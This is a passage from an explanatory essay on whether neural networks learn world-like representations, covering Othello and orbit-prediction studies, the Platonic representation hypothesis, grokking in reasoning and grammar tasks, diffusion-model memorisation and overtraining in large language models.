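However, the network may use more than its representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates the board and then works out the legal moves. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler shortcuts may be enough once few squares are empty. Changing the represented board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

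### The same board on a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the transfer test to Othello in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a trained network (continued its training) on a small number of labelled examples. They repeated this with many labellings and calculated two scores. The first is high if the network gives the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. The second is high if it tends to treat different boards differently. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

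A transformer trained on millions of Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with random starting weights, trained only on the small labelled datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84. So training on the games did not make the network more likely to rely on the board when learning a new task.

Vafa and colleagues also found evidence that networks rely instead on which moves are legal. When they fine-tuned a network to report the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. In all the designs they tested, networks tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves as alike. This is a task-like representation, because the training task requires only legal moves.

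These results are compatible with the probing experiments because the two methods measure different things. The linear probes of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg needed about 100,000 training samples, and they show that the full board can be read from the network. The transfer test shows which information a network uses when it has only a few examples of a new task. A network can therefore pass the decoding and intervention tests for the board and still fail the transfer test.

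The network's architecture may also matter. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on a simpler world, in which a walker moves along a line with five positions. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike, while an LSTM scored 0.78. A plausible reason is that an LSTM has to carry a summary from one step to the next, whereas a transformer can access every earlier step and needn't store the walker's position in one place.

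### Planets and routes

The best-known experiment by Vafa and colleagues concerns orbits. Kepler could predict the paths of the planets from geometric patterns, but Newton's law of gravitation explained those patterns and also answered other questions. According to that law, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

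They then fine-tuned the network to predict forces and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's law. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they applied the same method to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered the correct law every time.

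This comparison somewhat favours the second model. When the sun is much heavier than a planet, the planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the transformer may have had no way to infer that mass. But that wouldn't explain why none of the five formulas contains the inverse square of the distance. The transformer evidently predicted orbits without using a general law of force.

A very short training run probably doesn't explain the failure, since the network went through its data 25 times, but the network could still change much later in training. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the reason for the failure unclear. Vafa and colleagues point out that Lemos and others recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data in 2023, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

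Tests of next-step predictions can also miss an inconsistent map. An earlier paper by Vafa and others, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), tested networks trained on taxi routes. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same continuations. When the researchers tested this in a network trained on random routes, it scored 100% if they compared only the next step, but 50% if they compared longer continuations.

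The same paper tested the Othello networks of Li and colleagues by replacing each network's chosen move with a different legal one. The network trained on random games still produced near-perfect games, while the one trained on about 110,000 championship games failed immediately. The same design can therefore produce a robust or a fragile board representation, depending on the data. The random games were both more numerous and more varied, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

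### Seven tasks on one map

To separate the world from the task, Park trained small transformers on seven tasks about the same 5,075 cities. Each city had a random number as its name, and the networks never received its coordinates. In five of the tasks, the networks had to give the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction or the perimeter of a polygon. In the other two, they had to decide whether a city lies inside a polygon or whether two line segments cross.

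Each task had a million training examples. For distances, this is at most about 8% of all the pairs, so a lookup table of the training data would have failed on most new questions. Six of the tasks were learnable alone, and a linear probe could recover the coordinates from all six networks. The arrangement of the cities nevertheless depended on the task:

| Training task | Arrangement of the cities |
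|---|---|
| Distance | thin threads |
| Angle | a two-dimensional sheet |
| Compass direction | separate clusters |
| Inside a polygon | a diffuse cloud |

The distance network therefore passes the decoding test but fails the geometry test. This is surprising, because distance seems to be the task most directly related to a map's layout.

Park compared networks with a score called centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, it makes a table K of the inner products between the representations of every pair of cities, and adjusts the table so that the averages are zero. For two networks with tables K and L, the score is

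⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The score is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size.

Pairs of networks trained on different single tasks scored much lower than pairs trained on two or three tasks each, which reached about 0.85 in the later layers even when the two networks had no task in common. A network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable world map, visible along its main directions of variation without a probe. No network learned the line-crossing task alone, but networks could learn it alongside any other task.

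Every network processed 42 million examples in total, so more training doesn't explain the convergence. But the networks trained on several tasks saw more distinct examples, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of varied tasks from the effect of varied data.

In the same experiment, Park found that the arrangement of the cities was essentially fixed within the first 15% of training, or about 49,000 steps, although accuracy kept improving afterwards. The distance network's threads didn't become a map during the remaining 280,000 steps. This counts against the simplest version of the proposal to train networks far longer, at least in small transformers with weak weight decay. Training on a different set of tasks did change the geometry.

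### Adding a city to a trained network

Park also ran a version of the thought experiment by adding "Atlantis", a group of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean. Park then trained the network that had learned all seven tasks on 100,000 further examples of a single task, each involving at least one new city, mixed with some of the old data. If the network placed the new cities on its existing map, it should have been able to use them in the other six tasks.

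The network could use the new cities in all the tasks to a significant extent when the new examples were about angles, but only for distances when the examples were about distances. Three distances are enough in principle to locate a city, but the network trained on distance examples did not place the new cities on its map even after 100,000 of them. It handled the new cities more like the lookup table than like the network with coordinates.

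Fine-tuning on distance also did harm when combined with other tasks. Park expected a network fine-tuned on two tasks to do at least as well as one fine-tuned on the better of the two alone, but pairs that included distance often did worse. After fine-tuning on those pairs, a probe fitted to the old cities located the new ones with errors nearly ten times as large as after fine-tuning on other pairs. A network that learned the new cities from the beginning located them as well as any others, so the position of Atlantis wasn't the problem.

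A network can therefore have a good representation of what it has learned and still fail to fit new information into it during fine-tuning. The geometry test measures that existing representation, but the result of fine-tuning also depends on how the optimiser changes the weights. Park presents the link between a task's unusual geometry and poor transfer as a correlation, and tested only small networks of one design.

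### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Park's result supports part of a much broader claim. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. The shadows represent images and text, and on this view networks increasingly recover the world that produced them.

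The main measurement uses pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, it finds the k other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly. For the matching caption, it finds the k other captions that a language model represents most similarly. The alignment score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. Language models that predicted text better had higher alignment with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations to one another.

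Huh and colleagues suggest several causes of convergence. One is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Another is that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Park's experiments support the first explanation in a setting where the true map is known, but they don't test convergence between different network designs or between image and text models.

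John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the world in his natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains many molecules, but almost nothing about their individual positions affects the other side of the room. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, summarise nearly everything that matters at a distance. Wentworth argues that most physical systems have such summaries, and that many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, will use roughly the same ones. This gives a reason to expect convergence on particular features, whereas an alignment score shows only that two models have similar representations. Park's single-task networks are a reason for caution about both views, since they all learned about the same world but their representations of it were arranged differently.

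### How much of the convergence is real

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Similarity scores such as CKA are above zero even for unrelated representations, and this baseline rises with the ratio of dimensions to examples. Larger models have more dimensions, so they look more alike. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

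To correct for both effects, they shuffle the captions so that each picture has the wrong one, and repeat the whole measurement many times. They then set a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score s to

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, chance agreement is only about 1%, whatever the size of the model. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

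The correction probably matters less for Park's networks, because they are all the same size and the comparison uses far more examples (roughly 4,500 cities) than dimensions (256).

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. Shared neighbours are a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them, so a difference between their results could be due to either property. To measure global structure without exact distances, the researchers connected all the items in each representation by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also remained after the correction and generally grew with the models' ability. When the lengths of the shared links also had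 to match closely, agreement fell and the trend flattened. The evidence now favours the view that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those things are.

Two models can agree with each other without matching the world, since they might share a pattern that comes from what people choose to photograph and write about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It objects, among other things, that the statistical model of reality in the Platonic hypothesis isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis needs a better criterion for what a representation is about, because without one, spurious correlations may be counted as representation. It suggests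 a more active analysis based on tasks, which is closer to the intervention and transfer tests than to an alignment score.

### Fractured or clean

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that better performance brings better representations. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces (fracture) and mix concepts that should be independent (entanglement). For example, if separate parts of a network draw the left and right halves of a symmetrical face, the picture can be perfect, but a change to one half won't carry over to the other.

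Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull, a butterfly or an apple. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing among variations. The researchers used ordinary gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. The Picbreeder networks were much better organised internally. When the researchers gradually changed weights, even in random directions, the two kinds of network responded in clearly different ways.

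This is good evidence that the same output can come from very different internal structures. It is weaker evidence about large models, which learn from a vast range of examples instead of a single picture. It also compares two ways of finding a network, not shorter and longer training with one method. Park mentions fractured representations as one possible reason a network might fail to add Atlantis to its map.

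Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that individual neurons are mostly understandable. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks they misread such cases. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata preliminarily estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

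Other evidence supports the claim about unrelated concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once to a model's output in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, presents neurons as sparse, predictable units that researchers can describe concisely.

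According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a researcher has to follow more of them at once in a larger model.

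Cammarata's findings conflict more with the claim of entanglement than with the claim of fracture. A network could have one neuron for the left half of a face and another for the right. Each would be easy to describe, but the concept of the face would still be split between two neurons. Knowing what a neuron responds to also doesn't tell us whether distances between representations match the world, or whether the network can use those representations for a new task.

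The essay's evidence has little to do with training length. Cammarata attributes the main improvement in InceptionV1 to design changes. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original model were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the improved version, which had the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

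The evidence about training time comes mainly from observing how neurons develop. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". What a neuron detects can therefore broaden during training from a pattern of letters to the idea they stand for, but this doesn't show that training past the usual stopping point would make the network's representations more world-like.

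## Grokking in reasoning, grammar and image tasks

Researchers have also tested tasks more complex than arithmetic tables, training networks long after they fit the training data perfectly, with mixed results. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a structured solution can appear late in training. It studied networks that have to combine facts they have learned.

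### Chaining two facts

Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts, 40,000 in all. The facts have the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". Two facts that share an entity form a chain, and this one gives the year Barack's wife was born. The network has to answer without first writing down the name of the bridge entity, Michelle.

The training data contained all the single facts and some of the chains. The researchers kept 5% of the facts out of every training chain, so the network saw these isolated facts only on their own. They then tested the network on new chains of the other facts and on chains of the isolated facts.

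The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on a dataset with 7.2 chains for every familiar fact. The model fitted the training data by about step 14,000, but its accuracy on new chains of familiar facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then. It took roughly 50 times as many steps for that accuracy to become almost perfect. Accuracy on chains of isolated facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

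The researchers used two methods to see what had changed. The logit lens translates a representation in a middle layer into the token it would produce at the output. Causal tracing replaces a representation with the one from a different question and tests whether the answer changes. In the finished network, the lower layers retrieve the bridge entity, then the upper layers retrieve the required fact about it.

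The logit lens detected the bridge entity in the middle layers even at the start of the plateau, but replacing that representation had very little effect on the answer. This effect grew greatly during the plateau. The network therefore encoded the bridge entity long before it used it, and the lookup in the upper layers formed late.

Wang and colleagues attribute the change to circuit efficiency. A memorising circuit must store about 274,000 training chains as well as the 40,000 facts, whereas a circuit that chains facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. A network trained on 18 chains per fact reached 96.7% accuracy on new chains before it had finished fitting the training data, so generalisation was not delayed. Each fact can start only about 19 chains of familiar facts, so this network saw about 95% of the possible chains during training.

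Enlarging the world while keeping the ratio of chains to facts fixed did not change the relative speed of generalisation. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against a critical dataset size. But the result seems compatible with Varma and colleagues' reasoning. In modular addition, the rule doesn't need larger weights when the network sees more sums. Here the general solution has to store the facts too, so it needs larger weights as the world grows, just as memorising does.

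The circuit also explains why the network failed to chain isolated facts. The network found the right bridge entity, but its upper layers had no copy of the fact they needed, because no training chain had required that fact there. When the researchers made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, the network learned to chain isolated facts, though much more slowly than familiar ones.

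### Comparing two facts

In a related task, the network had to compare two of 1,000 entities on one of 20 attributes, such as age. Each attribute had 20 possible values. The network again generalised late, but it also succeeded on isolated facts. It looked up both values in parallel in the lower layers and compared them in the upper layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. The two values gradually became readable in the middle layers during the plateau, so a new representation developed along with the accuracy.

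A harder version left about 2,000 of the values out of the training data. The network could infer each missing value only from about 54 comparisons with other entities. After long training, it answered 99.3% of questions that compared two entities with missing values correctly. It also gave most of the missing values correctly when asked for them directly. The researchers found the same circuit as in the easier task. This is good evidence of a world-like representation, because the network had to infer values that are part of the process that generated the data.

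Wang and colleagues also gave the facts in a prompt to GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of the time. Neither scored above 37.3%, and guessing would score 33.3%. The comparison favours the small network because it had trained only on this world.

### Real questions and new facts

*Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) applied the method to questions based on Wikipedia. Its source dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has only about one combined fact for every two single facts, and a network trained on the original comparison questions never generalised late. The researchers therefore used a language model to write more facts of both kinds. This raised the ratio of combined to single facts to 8 for comparison questions, which asked whether two places are in the same country, and to 6.25 for chains.

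They then trained a GPT-2-style transformer from scratch for up to 300,000 steps. On questions about isolated facts, accuracy rose from 59% to 96% for comparisons but only from 3% to 7% for chains. The network still answered 93% of new chains of familiar facts correctly. Wang and colleagues found the same split. The gains were also modest when the facts came in full Wikipedia paragraphs instead of short statements. The experiment shows that late generalisation can occur with real names and places, but it did so only on a narrow set of questions and after the researchers had changed the data.

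In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether prolonged training produces a better network. They used transformers that share weights between layers. One fitted its training data by about step 100,000 but needed about a million steps to chain isolated facts reliably. The researchers trained another on additional chains that paired each isolated fact with a familiar one, placing the isolated fact first in some chains and second in others. Within 300,000 steps, all this network's correct answers on the test chains went through the bridge entity, as in the network that had trained for longer.

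The researchers also produced what they call fake grokking, by adding only chains in which the isolated fact came last. Accuracy rose late, but the logit lens didn't find the bridge entity in the middle layers. The logit lens could miss an entity that the network encodes in an unusual form, so this result alone isn't conclusive. However, these networks also did worse when taught 2,000 new facts, which they memorised but couldn't combine with old ones.

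Networks with the proper circuit could only partly do this. They could often use a new fact immediately if it came first in the chain, because the remaining step used familiar knowledge. If the new fact came last, they found the bridge entity but not the answer. He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that long training is mainly a substitute for more complete data. Their conclusion applies to networks with shared weights, the only kind they tested.

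### Late grammar

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, studied whether networks discover that sentences are built from nested phrases. One of their tasks is to turn a statement into a question. "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" A network could learn either of two rules from this example:

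- **Linear rule:** move the first auxiliary verb to the front.
- **Hierarchical rule:** move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front.

The two rules turn "The dog that can swim will sleep" into different questions. The hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can swim sleep?", while the linear rule gives "Can the dog that swim will sleep?" The training questions came only from statements for which both rules give the same result, so a network could get them all right using the wrong rule.

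The researchers trained transformers for 300,000 steps on this task and on a similar one about verb endings. When accuracy on the familiar kind of sentence levelled off, average accuracy on the revealing sentences was below 40% on the first task and below 50% on the second. By the end of training, it had risen to somewhat under 90% and 80%, respectively. Earlier studies had reported that ordinary transformers fail these tests, which Murty and colleagues attribute partly to stopping training too soon.

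They call the effect structural grokking. Unlike in ordinary grokking, the network can already answer new sentences of the familiar kind before the late improvement. During that improvement, it switches from one general rule to another.

Success depended on the number of layers as well as training time. Networks of medium depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones usually failed. The researchers measured how closely each network's computation resembled a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. This score rose during training at every depth and was highest at the depth that generalised best. But all the networks, including those that failed, developed tree structures close to the correct grammar. Accuracy on the revealing sentences therefore depended on how strongly tree-like the computation was, not just on whether a tree was present.

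### How the data chooses the rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that the late change depends on which statements the networks are trained to copy. The networks had to form questions and also copy some statements unchanged, which could have a clause in the middle, such as "The dog that can swim will sleep". When the researchers removed all copied statements with such a clause, none of 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied statement had one, the networks strongly favoured the rule.

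A clause in the middle of a sentence separates the subject from its verb, so nearby words no longer predict the verb well and tracking the sentence's structure becomes useful. If clauses come only at the end, nearby words are enough to predict the verb.

With a mixture of the two kinds, the outcome depended on the random start. Some runs settled on one rule and scored close to 100% or 0% on the revealing sentences. In other runs, accuracy on these sentences kept rising and falling, while accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The result of such a run depends partly on when the researcher stops training.

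The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. With fewer than 5 distinct structures among the copied statements, networks memorised what to do for each one. Between 5 and 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, networks reliably settled on a rule. When 99% of the copied statements had their clauses at the end, more variety among the rest made networks settle on the *linear* rule. Variety therefore makes a network more likely to learn a general rule, but not necessarily the one that generated the data.

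Qin and colleagues argue that structural grokking comes from competition between the two kinds of sentence. Without that competition, networks in their experiments learned one rule or the other straight away. This agrees with the two-hop results, where better data also removed the delay.

### Delayed robustness in image networks

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024), a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist such changes after about 10,000 steps, by which time its accuracy on ordinary test pictures had levelled off. By step 200,000, it was almost as accurate on the altered pictures as on the ordinary ones. Other image networks also became robust later than they became accurate, as did a small language model trained to predict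 Shakespeare's text one character at a time.

The explanation offered by Humayun and colleagues uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions. Within a region, its output is

f(x) = Ax + b,

and A and b change only at the region's edge, where some neuron switches on or off. The researchers estimated how many neurons switch within a small distance of each picture. This count rose while the networks fitted the data and later fell, as the edges moved away from the pictures and gathered near the boundaries between classes. The network then behaves more simply around each picture, which should make its answer harder to change with a small alteration.

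The attacks in these tests follow the slope of the loss, so they could also fail because rounding errors had made the slope zero, as happens in very confident networks. The count of switching neurons doesn't depend on the loss, so it is separate evidence that the networks changed. It shows that the function they compute became smoother around the data, but not that they had learned new features or a better representation of the objects in the pictures.

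The "always" in the title is too strong, because batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each neuron's activity across a batch of examples, prevented or greatly delayed the effect. In *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, published in Communications of the ACM, Baraniuk compares the late gain to the long practice a person needs to become an expert. The experiments support the comparison only in that performance became more stable with repetition.

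### Sparse networks for magnetic spins

In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) trained a network on 4,000 grids of 8 × 8 magnetic spins, like those in Manning-Coe and colleagues' physics task. The network had to sort the grids into four energy bands, so there was again a simple rule to learn.

Test accuracy stayed near 55% long after the network had fitted its training data, then rose to about 83%. At the same time, many weights shrank almost to zero, especially in the later layers. As with the *Omnigrok* results on images, the delay required unusually large initial weights, in this case seven times the usual size. Without weight decay, test accuracy never rose.

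In one test, Hutchison and Yevick flipped two spins in each training grid, which left about 80% of the grids in the same energy band. Accuracy on the altered grids was again only 55% before the late rise and about 85% after it. Labelling each one like the most similar training grid would have scored about 80%, so the memorising network did worse than this method before the rise.

The network became more accurate and sparser at the same time. The researchers suggest that its later layers came to process global features of the grid, but sparse weights don't show what those layers represent. In Manning-Coe and colleagues' experiment, neurons' activity tracked the energy even when the network didn't grok.

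### 1.5 million steps without success

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. A network with about 1,500 weights solved all four at its best checkpoints. Larger networks learned the other 196 problems but solved none of the missing four. The researchers then trained their largest network, with 10.6 million weights, for 1.5 million steps, and it still failed all 40 attempts at the missing problems.

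Barron and White conclude that memorisation can be a stable end state in large networks. The run shows that a large number of steps isn't enough, but it is weak evidence about what longer training could do, because weight decay would have had little effect. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and weight decay of 0.1, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by only about 14% over the run's 1.5 million steps. In the two-hop experiment, the same weight decay with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ would shrink them about a thousandfold in 700,000 steps.

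The task may also have been too small. Memorising only 196 problems may be more efficient than using any rule, in which case the theory of Varma and colleagues predicts no grokking. Even the smallest network hadn't learned arithmetic in general. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got every addition wrong and only 4.75% of subtractions right.

### Image generators that memorise later

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, reverse the order seen in grokking, generalising before they memorise. They learn from training pictures to which researchers have added noise. A model that perfectly minimised the training loss on a finite set of pictures would only reproduce those pictures.

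Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on small greyscale photographs of faces. The models produced good new faces after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number n of training pictures. They began to copy training pictures after about 300n steps, or roughly 307,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and 10 million for 32,768. Each model also has a limit on the number of training pictures, above which it can't memorise them however long it trains. The delay before copying also grew with n when every step used the whole training set, so seeing each picture less often doesn't fully explain it.

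According to *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), Favero and others independently found that the time to memorisation grows in proportion to the number of pictures. Model size matters too. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a model with 109 million weights began to generalise around epoch 1,024 and to memorise around epoch 10,000. By epoch 125,000 it was fully in its memorisation phase, while a model with 63 million weights was only beginning to memorise.

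The order is reversed because the general solution is easier to learn here. Bonnaire and colleagues explain that copying requires a very irregular function, while networks tend to learn smooth functions first. In modular addition, by contrast, networks memorise quickly and learn the rule slowly. Longer training moves a network towards whatever solution the loss and regularisation eventually favour, which is memorisation for a diffusion model trained on too few pictures.

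The usual remedy, which *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also recommends, is to stop training early, but it is hard to tell when, because a model can become more biased towards its training sample while still improving on new examples. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on separate sets of 1,024 faces and had both generate pictures from the same noise. As training continued, the two models' pictures at first became more alike, as they should if both are learning what faces look like in general. They then became less alike, each moving towards its own model's training pictures, while the test loss was still falling. The researchers attribute this to models first learning coarse structure, which is the same for both sets, and then finer details that depend more on individual pictures.

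### What the successes have in common

The clearest successes, in reasoning and grammar, met three conditions: the data followed a rule the network could find, the training set included enough of the examples that made the rule worth learning, and the network's design let it reuse what it had learned.

The evidence is strongest for the second condition, because researchers changed the data without changing the network. Training on more combined facts made late generalisation possible on the Wikipedia comparisons, and training on sentences with clauses in the middle did the same for the hierarchical rule. In both reasoning and grammar, suitable data could also remove most of the delay before generalisation.

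The need for a suitable design is clearest when a model must chain isolated facts. An ordinary transformer still failed at this after 2 million training steps because it had stored each fact where only one of the two lookups could reach it. A transformer with shared layers eventually succeeded.

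## Long training in large language models

The networks that learned to chain facts went over a small dataset many times, continuing long after they had fitted it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of a large language model's training, the model predicts each token in a vast collection of text from the ones before it, and it sees most of that text only about once. In a table of open models from the research organisation Epoch AI, the number of epochs is 1.00 for nearly every entry.

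The training loss also never gets close to zero, because most sentences can continue in several ways. After "she opened the", even a perfect predictor has to divide its probability among "door", "letter" and many other words. At a loss of 2, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.14 (geometric mean), whereas a grokking network typically gives the right answer on training examples a probability above 0.99 before the plateau begins.

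A large language model could not memorise most of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which contain nothing to generalise from, and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the network in Power and colleagues' division run could store roughly 1.4 million bits, far more than the 31,000 or so in its 4,656 training answers. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, could store about 29 billion bits but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 520 tokens per bit of capacity.

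A language model learns thousands of skills at different times, and its loss is an average over all of them. If a model suddenly learns something that lowers the loss from 5 to 1 on one token in 10,000, the average loss falls by only 0.0004, which is too little to see on the loss curve.

### Three ways to train longer

Training a language model for longer can mean giving it more new text, repeating the same text, or continuing on a narrow set of examples. Hoffmann and others put the compute-optimal amount of training text at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters (cited in Springer, Goyal and colleagues, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025).

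| | Different tokens | Passes | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute-optimal training** | 20 billion | 1 | 20 billion |
| **More new text** | 200 billion | 1 | 200 billion |
| **Repeated passes** | 20 billion | 10 | 200 billion |
| **Continued training on a narrow set** | 20 billion, then 10 million | 1, then 100 | 21 billion |

Training on more new text is overtraining in the sense defined earlier. Repeated passes over the same text take just as much computation but add no examples. Continued training on a narrow set, such as chemistry papers or model conversations, takes little computation, but every update fits the model to that set alone. With enough passes, a model can fit repeated or narrow data almost perfectly, as grokking requires, but it can't do this with new text because there is always text it hasn't seen.

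Developers have mostly chosen more new text. The figures below for the first four models come from Epoch AI. Those for the other three come from their makers, DeepSeek and Liquid AI, and from the news site The Decoder, which gives DeepSeek's exact token counts. Several of the models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The active parameters are the ones used to process a single token.

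| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion (all) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B (2024) | 70 billion (all) | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 33 billion (all) | 18 trillion | 554 | 554 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
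| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 350 million (all) | 28 trillion | 80,000 | 80,000 |

Whether the largest models are overtrained depends on whether one counts all their parameters or only the active ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about as many training tokens per parameter as Chinchilla, but more than 30 times as many per active parameter. Small models are clearly overtrained. LFM2.5-350M was trained on 4,000 times the compute-optimal amount of data, presumably because a small model takes little compute to run after training.

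### A claim of grokking in pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report that grokking occurs in practical pretraining, but at different times for different groups of data. They studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, at ten evenly spaced checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). For each of four subjects (mathematics, programming, common sense and organic chemistry), they took 10,000 samples of pretraining text and a set of benchmark questions.

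They count a text as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stays below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value. They chose a threshold for each subject so that 20 to 25% of the texts qualified before the last checkpoint. For chemistry, they varied the threshold from 1.5 to 2.0. At those losses, the model gives the correct token an average probability of only 0.22 to 0.14, so "memorised" here means the loss is fairly low and has stopped changing.

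OLMoE's raw checkpoints follow instructions poorly, so before testing them on benchmark questions, the researchers fine-tuned each one briefly with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. They removed the 10% of questions that the model seemed most likely to have seen in pretraining. For each remaining question, they recorded the checkpoint from which the model kept answering correctly, allowing at most one later mistake.

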